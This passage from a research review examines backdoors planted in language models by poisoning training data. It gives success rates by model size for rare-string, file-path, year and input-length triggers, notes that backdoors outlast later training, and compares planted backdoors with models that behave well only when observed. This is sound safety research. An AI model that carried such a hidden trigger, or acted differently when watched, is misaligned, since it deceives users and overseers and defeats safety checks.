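| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
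| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The figures rose after fine-tuning because a freshly pretrained model has not yet been trained to answer in the required format. The later stages hardly changed the figures. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Counting 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. In a single attempt, the largest model produced the command for 50.9 per cent of prompts with the file path and 1.8 per cent of prompts with the rare string. Results also varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path, the final figure ranged from 24 to 84 per cent.

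The experiment also limits how far Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents can be generalised. Hu and colleagues repeated the rare-string test on the largest model with only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had been enough to produce gibberish. The model produced the command for 1.4 per cent of prompts, again within 32 attempts and in a single training run.

The explanation from image networks, that inactive neurons receive almost no gradient, also fits here because none of the later training data contained the trigger. It would not apply to parts of the backdoor that ordinary text also activates, and changes in those parts could account for the slow decay that Souly and colleagues saw. None of these studies traced a backdoor's weights through safety training, so the explanation remains untested in language models.

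### Where the comparison breaks down

A watermark is a fixed arrangement of pixels that one filter can match, whereas a trigger in text can be a situation. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts rare strings with contextual triggers, such as the current year in the instructions that precede a conversation. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, regardless of its words. With 90 poisoned samples, the trigger worked in 91 per cent of cases on average. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked about as well on new paths (92.0 per cent success after fine-tuning) as on those in the poisoned documents (92.2 per cent).

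A language model can detect a trigger such as a year or a topic using features it already has for understanding ordinary text. The component that detects the trigger may therefore also be active on harmless inputs, and deleting it could remove knowledge the model needs. The Gaperon studies do not show whether this happens, because they examined fixed Latin phrases, the kind of trigger most like a watermark.

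The planted response differs too, because a language model produces a long sequence of tokens instead of one label. To change the language, the trigger may only need to influence the first few tokens, since a text that begins in French is likely to continue in French. To write code with a hidden flaw, the model must make a suitable choice at the right place in each program, and no fixed set of logits measures this. Kulumba and colleagues caution that triggers for harmful text, or backdoors from fine-tuning, may use quite different circuits. Antoun and colleagues add that a dangerous backdoor may have to release a behaviour that safety training normally suppresses, whereas Gaperon writes French anyway.

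Some researchers study models with planted backdoors as stand-ins for models that learn by themselves to behave well when observed and badly otherwise. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training may fail to remove a conditional behaviour once a model has it, but, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out, it does not show such behaviour arising spontaneously.

A behaviour that nobody planted could also have a different internal mechanism. A planted backdoor comes from many examples that pair one trigger with one response, which favours a compact detector. Without such examples, a behaviour might depend on many weak cues. Shortcuts in image classifiers give some reason to expect this, since the mark on carton pictures was a weaker cue than most planted triggers. The mechanism would also be harder to find. Lasnier and colleagues could identify trigger heads because they knew the real trigger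 and could compare it with fake ones. For an unplanted behaviour, researchers would first have to discover which inputs cause it.
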